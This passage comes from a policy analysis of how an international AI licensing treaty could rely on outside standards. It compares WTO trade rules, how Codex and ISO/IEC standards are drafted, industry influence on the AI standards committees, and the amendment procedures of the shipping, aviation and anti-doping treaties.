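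An AI treaty could still name the club, as the SPS Agreement names Codex, and its parties could accept the tests as binding among themselves. But they could not count on the WTO presumption if another country complained about the effect on trade.

### A ceiling in trade law, a floor in an AI treaty

Fontanelli (2011), in *ISO and Codex Standards and International Trade Law*, argues that WTO law turns international standards from a floor into a ceiling. A food standard is meant to secure a minimum level of safety, but in a trade dispute it determines how strict a government's rules can be before the government has to justify them.

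The rulings on burden of proof soften this, because a stricter state does not have to prove its case first. But unlike a state that stays at the level of the standard, it needs a justification ready, which in food safety means a risk assessment. WTO law places few constraints on a laxer state. Articles 3.1 and 2.4 apply to the rules a government chooses to adopt, so a government with no food safety or product rules would comply with both.

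An AI licensing treaty would address the opposite problem. Suppose Standard F, the invented standard from earlier, contains ten tests. Arcadia, a cautious state, requires all ten and four more before it grants a licence. Ruritania wants to attract developers and requires only six. The table applies the two WTO rules as if they governed AI licensing and compares them with a treaty clause that makes Standard F a minimum.

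| Rule | Arcadia: fourteen tests | Ruritania: six tests |
|---|---|---|
| SPS Article 3 | Lawful if a risk assessment supports the extra tests. The complaining state must first make a case that none does. | Possibly still "based on" Standard F. If not, a breach that no exporter has reason to complain about. |
| TBT Article 2.4 | Lawful, unless the extra tests contradict Standard F and the complaining state proves that Standard F would have met Arcadia's aims. | Probably a breach, because Ruritania left out relevant parts. Again, no exporter has reason to complain. |
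| Minimum in an AI treaty | Lawful without any justification. | A breach, if another party can discover and prove it. |

Trade law can ignore Ruritania because an importing country can protect itself. If Ruritania's food is unsafe, Arcadia can turn it away at the border. But a badly tested AI model could harm people in Arcadia without being sold there, for example if criminals used it to attack Arcadian hospitals over the internet. Arcadia's fourteen tests would not help, because its regulator would never have seen the model.

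Lax licensing is also harder to detect. An exporter whose goods are stuck at a border knows which rule stopped them and will press its government to act, but a developer that gets an easy licence in Ruritania has an incentive to keep quiet. The Appellate Body left the burden of proof on Peru partly because Peru could demand an explanation of a published regulation. In an AI dispute, the evidence might consist of confidential test results held by Ruritania's regulator.

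The parties to an AI treaty would therefore need reporting duties, inspections, or a rule that shifts the burden of proof to Ruritania. Article 4 of the SPS Agreement contains a model for such a rule. It lets an exporting country ask an importing country to accept different safety measures as equivalent. The exporter must "objectively" demonstrate that its measures achieve the importer's level of protection, and must give the importer reasonable access for inspection and testing. An AI treaty could similarly require a state that wanted to replace four of the ten tests to show the other parties that its own method worked equally well.

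Arcadia's freedom should perhaps have some limits too. The parties could ban discriminatory licensing without making every cautious regulator defend its level of safety.

### Whether the TBT Agreement covers AI models

The TBT Agreement covers goods, not services. A robot or medical device with AI software is a product in the ordinary sense. A chatbot that people use over the internet looks more like a service, while a model that customers download and run on their own computers is harder to classify. Da Fonseca Azevedo concludes that WTO members have avoided the question.

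In practice, governments often act as if the agreement applies. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the TBT Committee in November 2021. China responded in March 2022 that the definition of an AI system was too broad and that officials should not have access to source code. It later questioned the penalties and the procedures for checking compliance. Kenya notified a code of practice for AI under a customs heading for electrical machinery. These notifications show that governments find the committee useful for discussing AI rules, but they do not settle whether the agreement applies, because a government can notify a measure as a precaution and still deny in a dispute that the agreement covers it.

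Even if a model is a good, a licensing rule may not be a technical regulation. It would have to be mandatory, apply to an identifiable product and lay down that product's characteristics or related production methods. A requirement that a finished model refuse to help with cyberattacks might qualify. A rule that developers must guard their computers against theft during training is less likely to qualify, because it has little to do with the finished model's characteristics. In a 2014 dispute over seal products, the Appellate Body required a sufficient connection between a production method and the product's characteristics, but it declined to define exactly how close that connection must be. The regulator's examination of a licence application could instead count as a conformity assessment procedure, a term that covers testing, inspection and approval. The agreement also encourages the use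 of international standards for these procedures.

If a panel decided that access to a model was a service, the General Agreement on Trade in Services would apply. It deals with licensing directly, but its link to outside standards is weaker. If a government has made commitments in the relevant sector, a panel judging its licensing requirements must take account of international standards that the government applies.

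### Using a treaty's standard against a stricter state

Suppose Ruritania's developer cannot get a licence in Arcadia because its model failed one of the four extra tests. Ruritania complains at the WTO that Arcadia should have required only Standard F. Ruritania would first have to show that the TBT Agreement applies and that Standard F comes from an open and recognised body. An AI treaty that named the standard would make the body's recognition easier to prove, so the treaty could unintentionally provide some of Ruritania's evidence.

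Ruritania would then need to show that Arcadia had not used Standard F as a basis. Its success might depend on how Standard F is worded. If the standard describes ten tests that every model should undergo, requiring four more does not obviously contradict it. If it provides that a model passing the ten tests is fit for release, Arcadia's refusal looks more like the EC's refusal to let anyone sell fish under the name "Peruvian sardines".

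Ruritania would find it hardest to prove that Standard F was effective and appropriate for Arcadia's purposes. In the tuna case, the panel found that Mexico had not shown this for the AIDCP label at the level of protection the United States had chosen, and the Appellate Body did not review that finding. Arcadia could argue that it wanted to detect a danger that the ten tests miss. It would have a good chance if it could explain the danger and had applied the same tests to its own developers. A complaint could succeed against a government that had added tests without a clear reason, but the threat of a complaint might also discourage a cautious regulator with a small legal budget.

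A clause in the AI treaty allowing parties to be stricter would help, but perhaps not against complaints from countries outside the treaty. In a 2006 dispute over genetically modified crops, a WTO panel held that it need not take account of a biosafety treaty that the complaining states had not ratified. Including the same permission in the standard as well would be safer. If Standard F described its ten tests as a minimum, a regulator that added more could hardly be contradicting it.

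### Enforcement without a working appeals court

The WTO can no longer be relied on to finish such a dispute. Because the United States blocked new appointments, the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. A state that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it. In 2024 da Fonseca Azevedo still described the dispute system as not functioning, and saw committee discussions as one way governments were working around it. The EU, China and other members agreed in 2020 to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States did not join. A complaint about AI licensing that involved the United States could therefore end without a binding ruling, as complaints under the old Standards Code could.

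## Who writes the standards and who influences them

A government that dislikes a standard has its best chance of changing it while it is still a draft. In the hormones dispute, the EC had to defend its ban against Codex standards that its member states had already tried and failed to stop. The parties to an AI treaty could face the same problem with any standard their licensing duty referred to. Before choosing one, they would want to know who drafts it, comments on it and votes on it.

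### A Codex standard in eight steps

Codex's members are states and the EU. FAO and WTO's *Trade and Food Standards* (2017) counts 188 members, with over 99% of the world's population. They meet as the Commission, usually once a year, and specialist committees do most of the detailed work in between. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Procedural Manual* sets out eight steps for a new standard.

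| Step | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Commission | Approves the project and gives it to a specialist committee |
| 2 | The Codex secretariat | Arranges a first draft, often from a volunteer country or a group of countries |
| 3 | Governments and observer organisations | Comment on the draft |
| 4 | The specialist committee | Discusses the comments and amends the draft |
| 5 | The Commission | Adopts the text provisionally, as a draft standard |
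| 6 | Governments and observer organisations | Comment again |
| 7 | The specialist committee | Amends the text again |
| 8 | The Commission | Adopts the final standard |

A separate panel of scientists chosen by FAO and WHO writes the first draft of limits on drug or pesticide residues. The panel works out how much of a substance people can safely consume, and governments then decide whether to adopt the limit.

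Companies can take part in Codex through trade associations or national delegations. More than 200 outside organisations, many of them trade associations, have observer status, so they can comment and speak but not vote. Governments can also include company employees in their delegations. Participants can be open about commercial motives, because the procedure invites comments on how a standard would affect a country's economic interests, according to the Turkish Ministry of Agriculture and Forestry's Codex page.

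Large and wealthy countries have a further advantage because a host government runs each committee, pays for its meetings and supplies the chair. The ministry's list of hosts includes the United States for food hygiene, China for food additives, Canada for labelling and the Netherlands for contaminants.

A new project should normally take no more than five years. The Commission can skip steps 6 and 7 if members agree on the text at step 5. According to FAO, Codex adopted a uniform procedure for all its texts in 1993 and added a "critical review" in 2004, in which the executive committee checks whether projects are worthwhile and on schedule. Members are supposed to seek consensus first. If they cannot reach it, a simple majority of votes cast is enough, with one vote per country.

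### What changed at Codex after 1995

Cazzini (2019), in *Food Trade and Standards in the SPS Agreement*, calls Codex before 1995 a "Gentlemen's Club". A government could formally accept a standard, accept it with changes or do nothing. Doing nothing carried little legal risk until the SPS Agreement took effect in January 1995. Cazzini argues that the WTO then brought politics into Codex and strengthened its reliance on science.

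The Commission's next meeting, in July 1995, supports both points. Members adopted standards for growth hormones in beef by secret ballot, with 33 votes for, 29 against and seven abstentions. They also adopted principles that tied Codex decisions to scientific evidence. Under these principles, a country that agreed on the necessary level of health protection but had other objections could decline to accept a standard without necessarily preventing its adoption.

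The quarrel began before the SPS Agreement. Members voted down limits for the hormones in 1991, when the agreement was still under negotiation and the United States and the EC were already fighting over the ban. The agreement then gave both sides much more to win or lose.

The 2012 vote on ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner, was closer still. The United States and Brazil wanted Codex to set limits for residues in meat, while the EU, China and Russia were opposed. The limits had been stuck at step 8 since 2008, and members adopted them by 69 votes to 67. If one government had switched from yes to no, the vote would have tied at 68 and the limits would have failed. The SPS Agreement gives a standard adopted by two votes the same weight as one that nobody opposed.

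The best-known count of industry's presence dates from just before the change. *Cracking the Codex* (1993), by Natalie Avery, Martine Drake and Tim Lang, used attendance lists from meetings held between 1989 and 1991. About a quarter of the roughly 2,500 participants represented industry, and Nestlé sent more people than most countries did. About 1% of participants represented public-interest groups.

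Attendance is a crude measure of influence. A delegation has one vote however many company employees it includes, and a government may bring them for their knowledge and then ignore their wishes. But the imbalance existed when Codex standards were still only advice, and companies have had more reason to attend since that changed.

### An ISO/IEC standard from proposal to publication

Some of the national standards bodies that belong to ISO and IEC are private, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), while China's is part of the government. Each has one vote and decides domestically how to cast it, usually through a committee of interested companies and experts.

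A standard normally goes through these stages:

1. Proposal. The national bodies that participate in the relevant committee vote on whether to start. Two thirds of those voting must agree, and four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must promise to supply experts.
2. Working draft. A small working group writes the text under a project leader. National bodies nominate the experts, who then act in a personal capacity. Their employers usually pay for their time and travel.
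3. Committee draft. The national bodies on the committee comment, usually over at least eight weeks, and the working group revises the text until the committee's leaders judge that there is consensus.
4. Enquiry. All national bodies can vote on the draft over 12 weeks. It passes if two thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count.
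5. Final approval. National bodies vote again over eight weeks, this time without making technical changes. The committee can skip this vote if the draft passed at the enquiry stage.
6. Publication.

The whole process takes about three years, although ISO also offers faster tracks of 18 and 24 months. Part of that time goes to translation and voting. For example, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that ISO registered the enquiry draft of a standard for recording what AI systems do on 17 September 2025. Translation then took two months, and a three-month vote was due to open on 18 November, so the working group could not start on the comments until five months after registration.

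ISO and IEC have much higher voting thresholds than Codex. The hormone standards won 53% of the votes for and against, and the ractopamine limits 51%, so both would have failed under ISO and IEC rules. An AI standard that passed would therefore have broader support than either of those Codex texts. But a minority can also block changes. If all 40 countries participating in the AI committee in 2024 voted on a revision, and nobody else did, 11 votes against would defeat it, even if the other 29 wanted it because developers had learned to pass the old tests too easily.

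By the time national bodies vote, most of the text is usually settled. One well-prepared expert may be able to get a chapter rewritten quickly in the working group, but rewriting it at the enquiry stage means persuading dozens of countries to reopen a compromise. Influence over the draft therefore depends heavily on who attends the working group.

### Who sits on the AI committees

JTC 1/SC 42 is ISO and IEC's joint committee on AI, and ANSI runs its secretariat. ISO publishes a list of the participating countries but not of the experts and their employers, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many of the experts work for AI developers.

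More is known about JTC 21, the European counterpart, which drafts harmonised standards for the EU AI Act. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies, set it up in 2021. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 committee members in *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, or 55% together. Academics made up 16% and civil society 9%. Almost a quarter of the business members represented US companies, according to *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025).

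The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, told the campaigners that civil society groups and experts in fundamental rights were much more involved than in other product-safety work. In a later reply to the European Ombudsman, it cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had started in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

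Much of the difference between these figures may come from the consultants. A self-employed consultant could tick "independent" on a questionnaire and still appear in the campaigners' business total. Without the 24 consultants, companies account for 38% of the 143 members. Whether a consultant belongs with the companies depends on their clients, which the committee does not publish. Some members may also have chosen not to answer the questionnaire.

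The Commission could not settle the matter itself. It told the Ombudsman that the list of members on the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not where the expert works. Under the code of conduct, participants who use information from meetings may also reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" without consent. Seven Commission officials had registered as observers. They could explain the law and criticise drafts, but they had no vote and did not write the text.

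In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked for small groups of already active experts to finish six delayed drafts of AI standards. To save time, they also allowed JTC 21 to skip the final vote on a draft that had passed its public enquiry. The ETUC newsletter reports that some experts in the working groups objected. The working groups could still comment on the results, but a newcomer would have found it harder to affect the text.

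### The Ombudsman's request of November 2026

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, make minutes and working papers public, and ensure a better balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry that September. In an April 2026 letter, she asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had any legal means of requiring more transparency from the standards bodies (Anjinho 2026).

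The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that Anjinho found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026. The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it would review the finished standards properly before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and added several suggestions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made the request public on 27 November.

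The campaigners had accused the Commission of breaking rule-of-law principles, and the finding went against them on that main charge. They did better on the practical point, but an Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and the Commission can influence the committee only indirectly. The parties to an AI treaty would have even less direct influence, unless they made transparency a condition of using a standard.

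### China's part in the work

China has made a large, state-organised effort to develop AI standards. *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives figures that the country's market regulator released on 24 November. Of the 78 standards, 29 cover general subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness. The other 49 cover particular uses, such as smart cities and manufacturing, and the regulator coordinated 15 technical bodies to produce them.

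In *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案*, a report for China's state broadcaster, Wang and Cao (2026) write that China has nearly 400 registered experts across ISO and IEC's work on AI. In SC 42, it has 155 expert registrations and is represented in every working group. The 155 figure counts registrations, not people, so someone who sits in three working groups may be counted three times.

These figures show effort more clearly than control. Leading a standard generally means supplying the project leader, who decides what goes into the first draft and how to respond to comments. That is a real advantage, but the draft still needs other countries' support, and China has one vote at the enquiry stage, the same as Luxembourg. The total of 78 also includes standards still in development, and nearly two thirds are standards for particular industries that matter little for licensing frontier AI.

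One project closer to the subject is guidance that China and several other countries are drafting on the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Chinese officials call it the first international standards proposal on governing generative AI. It appears to be the technical specification that ETUC listed in November 2025 as an approved SC 42 project. A technical specification needs only the committee's approval, not a vote of all national bodies. If a treaty referred generally to "international standards", governments might disagree about whether such a document counted.

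### Why early and organised participants win

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argued that technical strength and market size are not enough for a company to get its way on a standard. The company also has to hear about a proposal early and have a national body that can present its position effectively. Once a draft has taken shape, latecomers mostly have to accept it and pay to change their products.

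Their main evidence was a comparison of two fields, backed by surveys of companies in the United States and Europe. In ISO and IEC, American firms had less influence than the size of their economy would suggest. Hundreds of American organisations wrote competing standards, and ANSI struggled to pass on information to them or speak for them all. European countries typically had one central body that did both. In accounting standards, American firms had the advantage, because the United States had a single dominant standard-setter and Europe was more divided. National wealth therefore could not fully explain how much influence firms had.

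The surveys relied partly on companies' own accounts of their influence, and they predate the present AI industry. Multinational AI companies can also take part through subsidiaries in several countries, so it matters less whether any one national body is well organised. Still, the theory fits China's strategy of placing experts in every working group. If it is right, Ruritania, the lax state from the earlier examples, could weaken Standard F without breaking the treaty. For example, if Ruritania's developer sent experts to the working group from the start and other countries sent theirs two years later, the developer might get four of the ten tests dropped before anyone voted.

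### The case for leaving the work to industry

Defenders of the system reply that companies dominate the committees because they employ the people who understand the technology. Mueller and Yoo (2025) point out in *Taking Standards Seriously* that governments have to compete for staff with firms that pay new AI PhDs as much as $800,000. Engineers who build and test models also see failures first and can tell a committee whether a proposed test works outside a laboratory. The Commission made a similar point to the Ombudsman, adding that companies are the main users of harmonised standards.

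Mueller and Yoo go further and argue that private standards outperform traditional regulation because they draw on more expertise, adapt faster and cross borders more easily, and because rival standards can compete until the better one wins. They admit that large firms might use their superior knowledge to write rules that suit themselves or raise their rivals' costs. But they think critics compare standards with an ideal regulator that does not exist. In their view, an open process that includes civil society can keep the problem manageable, as can the threat that governments will step in if standards are too weak.

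*AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, also defends open, consensus-based procedures. It argues that the time they take produces better results and more public trust, and that laws should cite the standards instead of setting their own technical requirements. It concedes that standards often lag behind AI development, and complains that some participants use the drafting process to push their own public policy or trade interests.

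The argument from expertise is strong, and a treaty that ignored it would probably get bad tests. The claim that standards outperform regulation is harder to apply to a licensing duty, because Mueller and Yoo are defending voluntary standards, which firms can abandon for better ones. An exclusive reference in a treaty would end competition between standards, because every developer would need to follow Standard F to get a licence. Companies would then have more reason to make Standard F easy to pass.

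Mueller and Yoo also rely on public pressure. They imagine companies moving to a lenient standards body while civil society and academics stay behind and write a stricter standard. In their view, a company that chose the weaker standard would risk a public backlash. A backlash might follow a visible split between two organisations. It is less likely when a company persuades one working group to remove a sentence, and the group's minutes and members' employers are confidential.

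### Paying for other people to take part

The EU already funds groups that represent some of the interests underrepresented in standards-setting. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission reports average annual grants of €1.37 million for ANEC, which represents consumers, €833,000 for the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, received €1.65 million. These grants cover all the groups' work on standards, from toys to AI.

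The money has paid for active participation. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group, ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and Small Business Standards chairs the working group on risk management, but ECOS mostly monitors the AI work. The Commission acknowledges that these organisations still struggle with long projects, travel costs and a shortage of people who know how standards work.

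Funding in Europe does not guarantee a presence at the international committee. None of the contributors to ETUC's newsletter could attend SC 42's plenary meeting in Sydney in October 2025, so they had to report on it from the documents. An AI treaty that relied on ISO and IEC would need to fund people to take part in international committees, including experts from poorer countries. Codex is a precedent: FAO and WHO have run a trust fund since 2003 to help such countries participate in it.

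The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has proposed a central hub to support civil society groups. A hub could follow dozens of drafts and send specialists only to those that mattered, which would help groups that cannot spare anyone for three years. Grants to individuals are another option. The European Commission's *General FAQ* reports that the StandICT programme has given over €7 million to more than 900 European standards experts. That averages less than €8,000 each, which covers some travel and a few weeks' work but is hardly enough to match a company that pays someone to follow a standard full time.

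### Balancing the votes

Another remedy is to limit each interest's share of the votes. ANSI's rules for American standards normally limit each interest category to a third of the members of a group that approves a safety standard. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power.

Applying ANSI's limit to JTC 21 would require large changes. Suppose the 78 business members in the campaigners' count formed one category. To reduce their share to a third of the committee, the other interests would have to add 91 members to their existing 65, or business would have to give up 46 seats. Cutting business seats would probably remove some of the best technical experts.

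Separate chambers avoid this because they can have equal power without equal numbers. But if every chamber had to approve a text, each would have a veto. The old edition would stay in force whenever companies blocked a harder test or civil society blocked a weak one. A veto is also less useful to people who missed the drafting, since they can reject a bad test but cannot easily write a better one during an eight-week vote.

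In ISO, IEC and CEN, countries hold the formal votes, so balancing interests would require changes within each national body or a new kind of international committee. The EU made a more modest change in 2022, requiring that only national standards bodies take the key decisions on standards the Commission requests. This limits the voting power of foreign companies in organisations that have companies as members, but it doesn't change who sits in the working groups.

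### Disclosure, and questions to keep out of standards

Publishing the names of the experts' employers and the consultants' clients would cost much less than either of the other remedies. It would not change the votes, but governments could see whether the people who weakened a test worked for companies that had trouble passing it.

The Commission rejected the campaigners' proposal to copy the rules for its own expert groups, under which members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that this would exclude AI companies and deprive the committee of their knowledge. That is a good reason not to ban conflicts of interest, but it doesn't apply to disclosing them, because a Google engineer can name Google as an employer and still take part. The Commission's only response on disclosure was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.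 Publishing a list of members and their employers, without recording who said what, would largely address a better objection to disclosure, which is that experts may speak more frankly when their names stay private.

Treaty parties could insist on such a list before they referred to a standard. They would have the most leverage then, because a standards body gains prestige and sales when governments adopt its work. Once the reference was in force, threatening to remove it would also put the licensing system at risk.

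*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes that EU law should define areas where standards cannot be used, such as ethical values and fundamental rights. In the equivalent for frontier AI, experts would write Standard F's method for testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and governments would decide how much help is too much for a licence. Experts could still make a strict limit easy to meet by choosing easy test questions, so governments would need some technical staff of their own to check the questions.

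## How a revised standard takes effect for treaty parties

An AI treaty needs a rule for when a new edition of a standard binds its parties. If the treaty cites the standard by date, they stay bound by the old edition, but if it gives no date, the new edition binds them at once. Treaties on shipping, aviation and doping in sport take a middle course, in which a change takes effect unless enough governments object within a fixed time.

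The practice of keeping technical rules separate from a treaty's main text is much older than these treaties. *Methods to Expedite Environment Protection* (Contini and Sand, 1972) cites the telegraph convention of 1875, whose members could adjust the technical rules so easily that the convention itself needed no diplomatic revision until 1932.

### Tacit acceptance in shipping

IMO adopted its present method after the ordinary one had failed. Under the 1960 version of the SOLAS safety treaty, two thirds of the parties had to accept an amendment before it took effect. According to IMO's *Conventions*, a guide to how its treaties work, governments adopted amendments to SOLAS six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. In 1974 they had to adopt a new convention that included all of the amendments.

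The 1974 convention introduced tacit acceptance, under which a government is treated as accepting an amendment unless it objects. For most of the technical rules, the parties have two years to object, and IMO's safety committee can shorten this to one. An amendment fails only if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.

MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, works in much the same way. Article 16 appears in acts.co.za's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act* (1986), a copy of the South African law that carries out the treaty. A change to a technical annex normally goes through four steps:

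1. A party proposes the change, and IMO circulates it at least six months before a committee considers it.
2. The committee adopts the change if two thirds of the parties present and voting agree.
3. The parties have at least ten months to object. A third of them can block the change, as can any group with half of the world's tonnage.
4. If they do not block it, the change enters into force six months later.

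An amendment therefore takes at least 16 months from adoption to take effect, or 22 months from circulation. In October 2016, for example, IMO adopted rules for collecting data on ships' fuel use and gave the parties until 1 September 2017 to object. The rules took effect on 1 March 2018. Tacit amendments usually take 18 to 24 months, according to IMO's guide.

A party that cannot block an amendment can still opt out of it, and MARPOL then treats it as a non-party for that amendment only. MARPOL's tonnage rule gives more weight to states with large fleets. An AI treaty could use computing power instead of tonnage, but this would probably let the United States block changes alone.

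### A dispute over the procedure itself

Tacit acceptance only speeds up the stage after adoption. IMO's Net-Zero Framework, a plan to limit greenhouse gas emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed the limits, has been stalled before adoption since 2025. In April of that year, 63 countries voted for the text and 16 opposed it, according to gCaptain's *IMO Delays Adoption of Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*. By October, when governments met to adopt it, the Trump administration was threatening supporters with tariffs and sanctions.

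The United States and Saudi Arabia also reportedly proposed explicit acceptance. MARPOL lets the committee choose this procedure when it adopts a change to an annex. Two thirds of the parties must then accept the change, and together they must account for at least half of the world's shipping tonnage.

BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), from a shipping trade association, explains why this mattered. The draft contained fixed dates that started as soon as the 16-month period ended. Under explicit acceptance, some of those dates might have passed before the framework entered into force, which could have made the requirements retroactive.

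The committee adjourned for a year without voting on which procedure to use. The vote to adjourn was 57 to 49, with 29 states abstaining or absent, as the law firm King & Spalding reports in *Impacts of Postponed IMO Vote on Global Carbon Pricing Rules on Shipping*. The adjournment also delayed three fairly uncontroversial amendments that IMO had bundled with the framework, including one on ship emissions in the north-east Atlantic.

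On 4 December 2026 governments deferred the decision again (World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026)). They approved a weaker outline as the basis for further talks, and the measures will now start in 2029 at the earliest, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

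Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations also object to using MARPOL's annex on air pollution for this purpose, because they think mandatory payments fall outside its scope. Article 16 of MARPOL requires any change to an annex to relate to that annex's substance. An AI treaty with a quick procedure for updating test methods would face the same objection if somebody used it to introduce licence fees or a cap on training compute. Its parties would do well to keep urgent test updates separate from such proposals, and to count deadlines from entry into force instead of fixing calendar dates.

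### Aviation standards and filed differences

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), another UN agency, has a council of elected member states that can adopt standards by a two-thirds vote. The standards go into annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944, the basic treaty on civil aviation. Contini and Sand point out that the convention has a simplified procedure for adding new annexes, while its 1919 predecessor had one only for changing existing annexes. An annex on aircraft noise took effect this way in 1971. An AI treaty might need the same power to add annexes if models developed a dangerous capability that its negotiators had not foreseen.

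Once ICAO's council adopts a standard, member states have at least three months to register disapproval, and only a majority of them can stop it. A state that finds the standard impracticable can depart from it without permission, but must notify ICAO of the difference between the standard and its own rules. When the council amends a standard, a state that will not change its rules has 60 days from adoption to send this notice, and ICAO informs the other members.

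A state whose rules are weaker than ICAO's minimum standards still risks having its aircraft turned away abroad. Under the Chicago Convention, other states must recognise its pilot licences and airworthiness certificates only if the rules behind them at least equal those standards. An AI treaty could likewise let Arcadia refuse to recognise licences that Ruritania granted under an old edition of a standard, although a refusal would only keep the models off the Arcadian market.

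### The anti-doping convention

Governments write the standards at IMO and ICAO. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) is closer to the outside bodies that an AI treaty might rely on, because it is a private foundation, established under Swiss law in 1999. WADA writes the World Anti-Doping Code, a set of rules for sports organisations, and the Prohibited List of substances and methods.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) is a private foundation, so it cannot impose duties on states. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, therefore adopted a convention in 2005 that gives some of WADA's documents force in international law. *International Convention Against Doping in Sport* (2012), the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's edition, shows how the convention separates those documents from the rest.

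| WADA document | Place in the convention | Effect on states |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited List | Annex I | Binding |
| Standards for Granting Therapeutic Use Exemptions, which cover athletes who need a banned medicine | Annex II | Binding |
| World Anti-Doping Code | Appendix 1 | For information, but states commit themselves to its principles |
| International Standard for Laboratories | Appendix 2 | For information |
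| International Standard for Testing | Appendix 3 | For information |

In practice, the binding and non-binding documents are not fully separate. The binding 2012 Prohibited List uses an article of the non-binding Code to define one of its categories, so a reader needs the Code to understand the List fully. The convention also defines an accredited laboratory as one that WADA has accredited. WADA therefore decides which laboratories qualify, even though its laboratory standard does not bind states.

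The convention is also inconsistent about editions. It defines the Code as the version WADA adopted in March 2003, although WADA has revised it several times since. But it refers to the most current version of the laboratory and testing standards.

Article 34 sets out how a new Prohibited List replaces the old one:

1. WADA changes the list and notifies UNESCO's director-general. The article permits this notice but does not require it, so WADA controls whether the treaty's version changes.
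2. The director-general sends the new list to all parties as a proposed amendment.
3. The parties have 45 days to object. The list is approved unless two thirds of all parties do so.
4. The director-general notifies the parties of the approval, and the list enters into force 45 days later.
5. A party that has given notice that it does not accept the new list keeps the old one.

The two waiting periods add up to 90 days. WADA normally publishes each year's list by 1 October for use from 1 January, which is 92 days later, so a list published on 1 October leaves UNESCO only two days to send the notices.

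The threshold in step 3 makes it very hard for governments to block a new list. In a treaty with 20 parties, 14 would have to object within 45 days, and any government that missed the deadline would in effect count as a supporter. The right to opt out protects an individual state much better. The article treats objecting and refusing to accept as separate acts, so a government that wanted to be safe would give notice of both.

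Changing the convention's main text takes much longer. Half of the parties must agree within six months before the proposal goes to their conference, which normally meets every two years. Two thirds of those voting must then adopt it, and two thirds of the parties must ratify it. The change takes effect three months later, and only for the parties that have ratified it.

Governments may accept the quick procedure for the list because their duties under it are mild. They must restrict the availability of banned substances only "where appropriate", and they can carry out the convention through policies or administrative practices instead of laws. The list's effect on athletes also hardly depends on the treaty, because sports federations apply WADA's list through their own rules.

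Under an AI licensing duty, one new test could stop a company from releasing a model that cost billions of dollars to develop. No federation of developers would already be enforcing the test, and governments would come under heavy pressure to object. They would probably want a blocking threshold well below two thirds.

### Objections and silent non-compliance

There is little public data on how often states object, but successful objections appear to be rare in shipping. BIMCO says that changes to MARPOL are usually uncontentious and that tacit acceptance has been the norm for the past 50 years. In one typical case, no party objected to revised criteria for identifying harmful packaged substances, which took effect in March 2016 (University of Oregon's *Amendments To Annex III of the Protocol of 1978*).

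Revised anti-doping documents have also taken effect. The 2012 British edition contains a Prohibited List from January 2012 and exemption standards from January 2011, while the 2006 edition had versions of both from January 2006. This shows that the procedure works, but not how many states opted out.

The number of differences filed with ICAO would be a poor measure of compliance. A state that files nothing may follow every standard, or its officials may never have compared the standards with their own law. Since 1999 ICAO has audited states' safety oversight instead of relying only on what they report.

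IMO cannot enforce its shipping treaties, but port inspectors provide another check because they can stop a ship from sailing if its condition clearly does not match its certificates. The anti-doping convention relies mainly on states' reports on themselves every two years, and a voluntary fund has to pay for any further monitoring.

AI has no equivalent of port inspections for ships, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a regulator still uses edition 1 of a standard or has moved to edition 2. An AI treaty could require each party to confirm by a deadline that its law applies the new edition and to publish the relevant text. Failing to confirm would then itself be a breach, which is easier to prove than poor testing.

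Even a state that intends to comply may need new legislation. In 2025, Botswana passed an act to bring the anti-doping convention into its national law, twenty years after UNESCO adopted the convention (Botswana Laws (2025)).

### The delays compared

An amendment that states must ratify has no deadline for taking effect. In November 1993, IMO's members adopted an amendment to its founding treaty to enlarge its council. Under the rule described in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, the amendment would take effect twelve months after two thirds of the members had accepted it. According to the United Nations treaty record, it took effect on 7 November 2002, nine years after adoption.

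The table compares the procedures for a treaty with 20 parties. The times are counted from when the standards body adopts the revision and do not include time for any national legislation.

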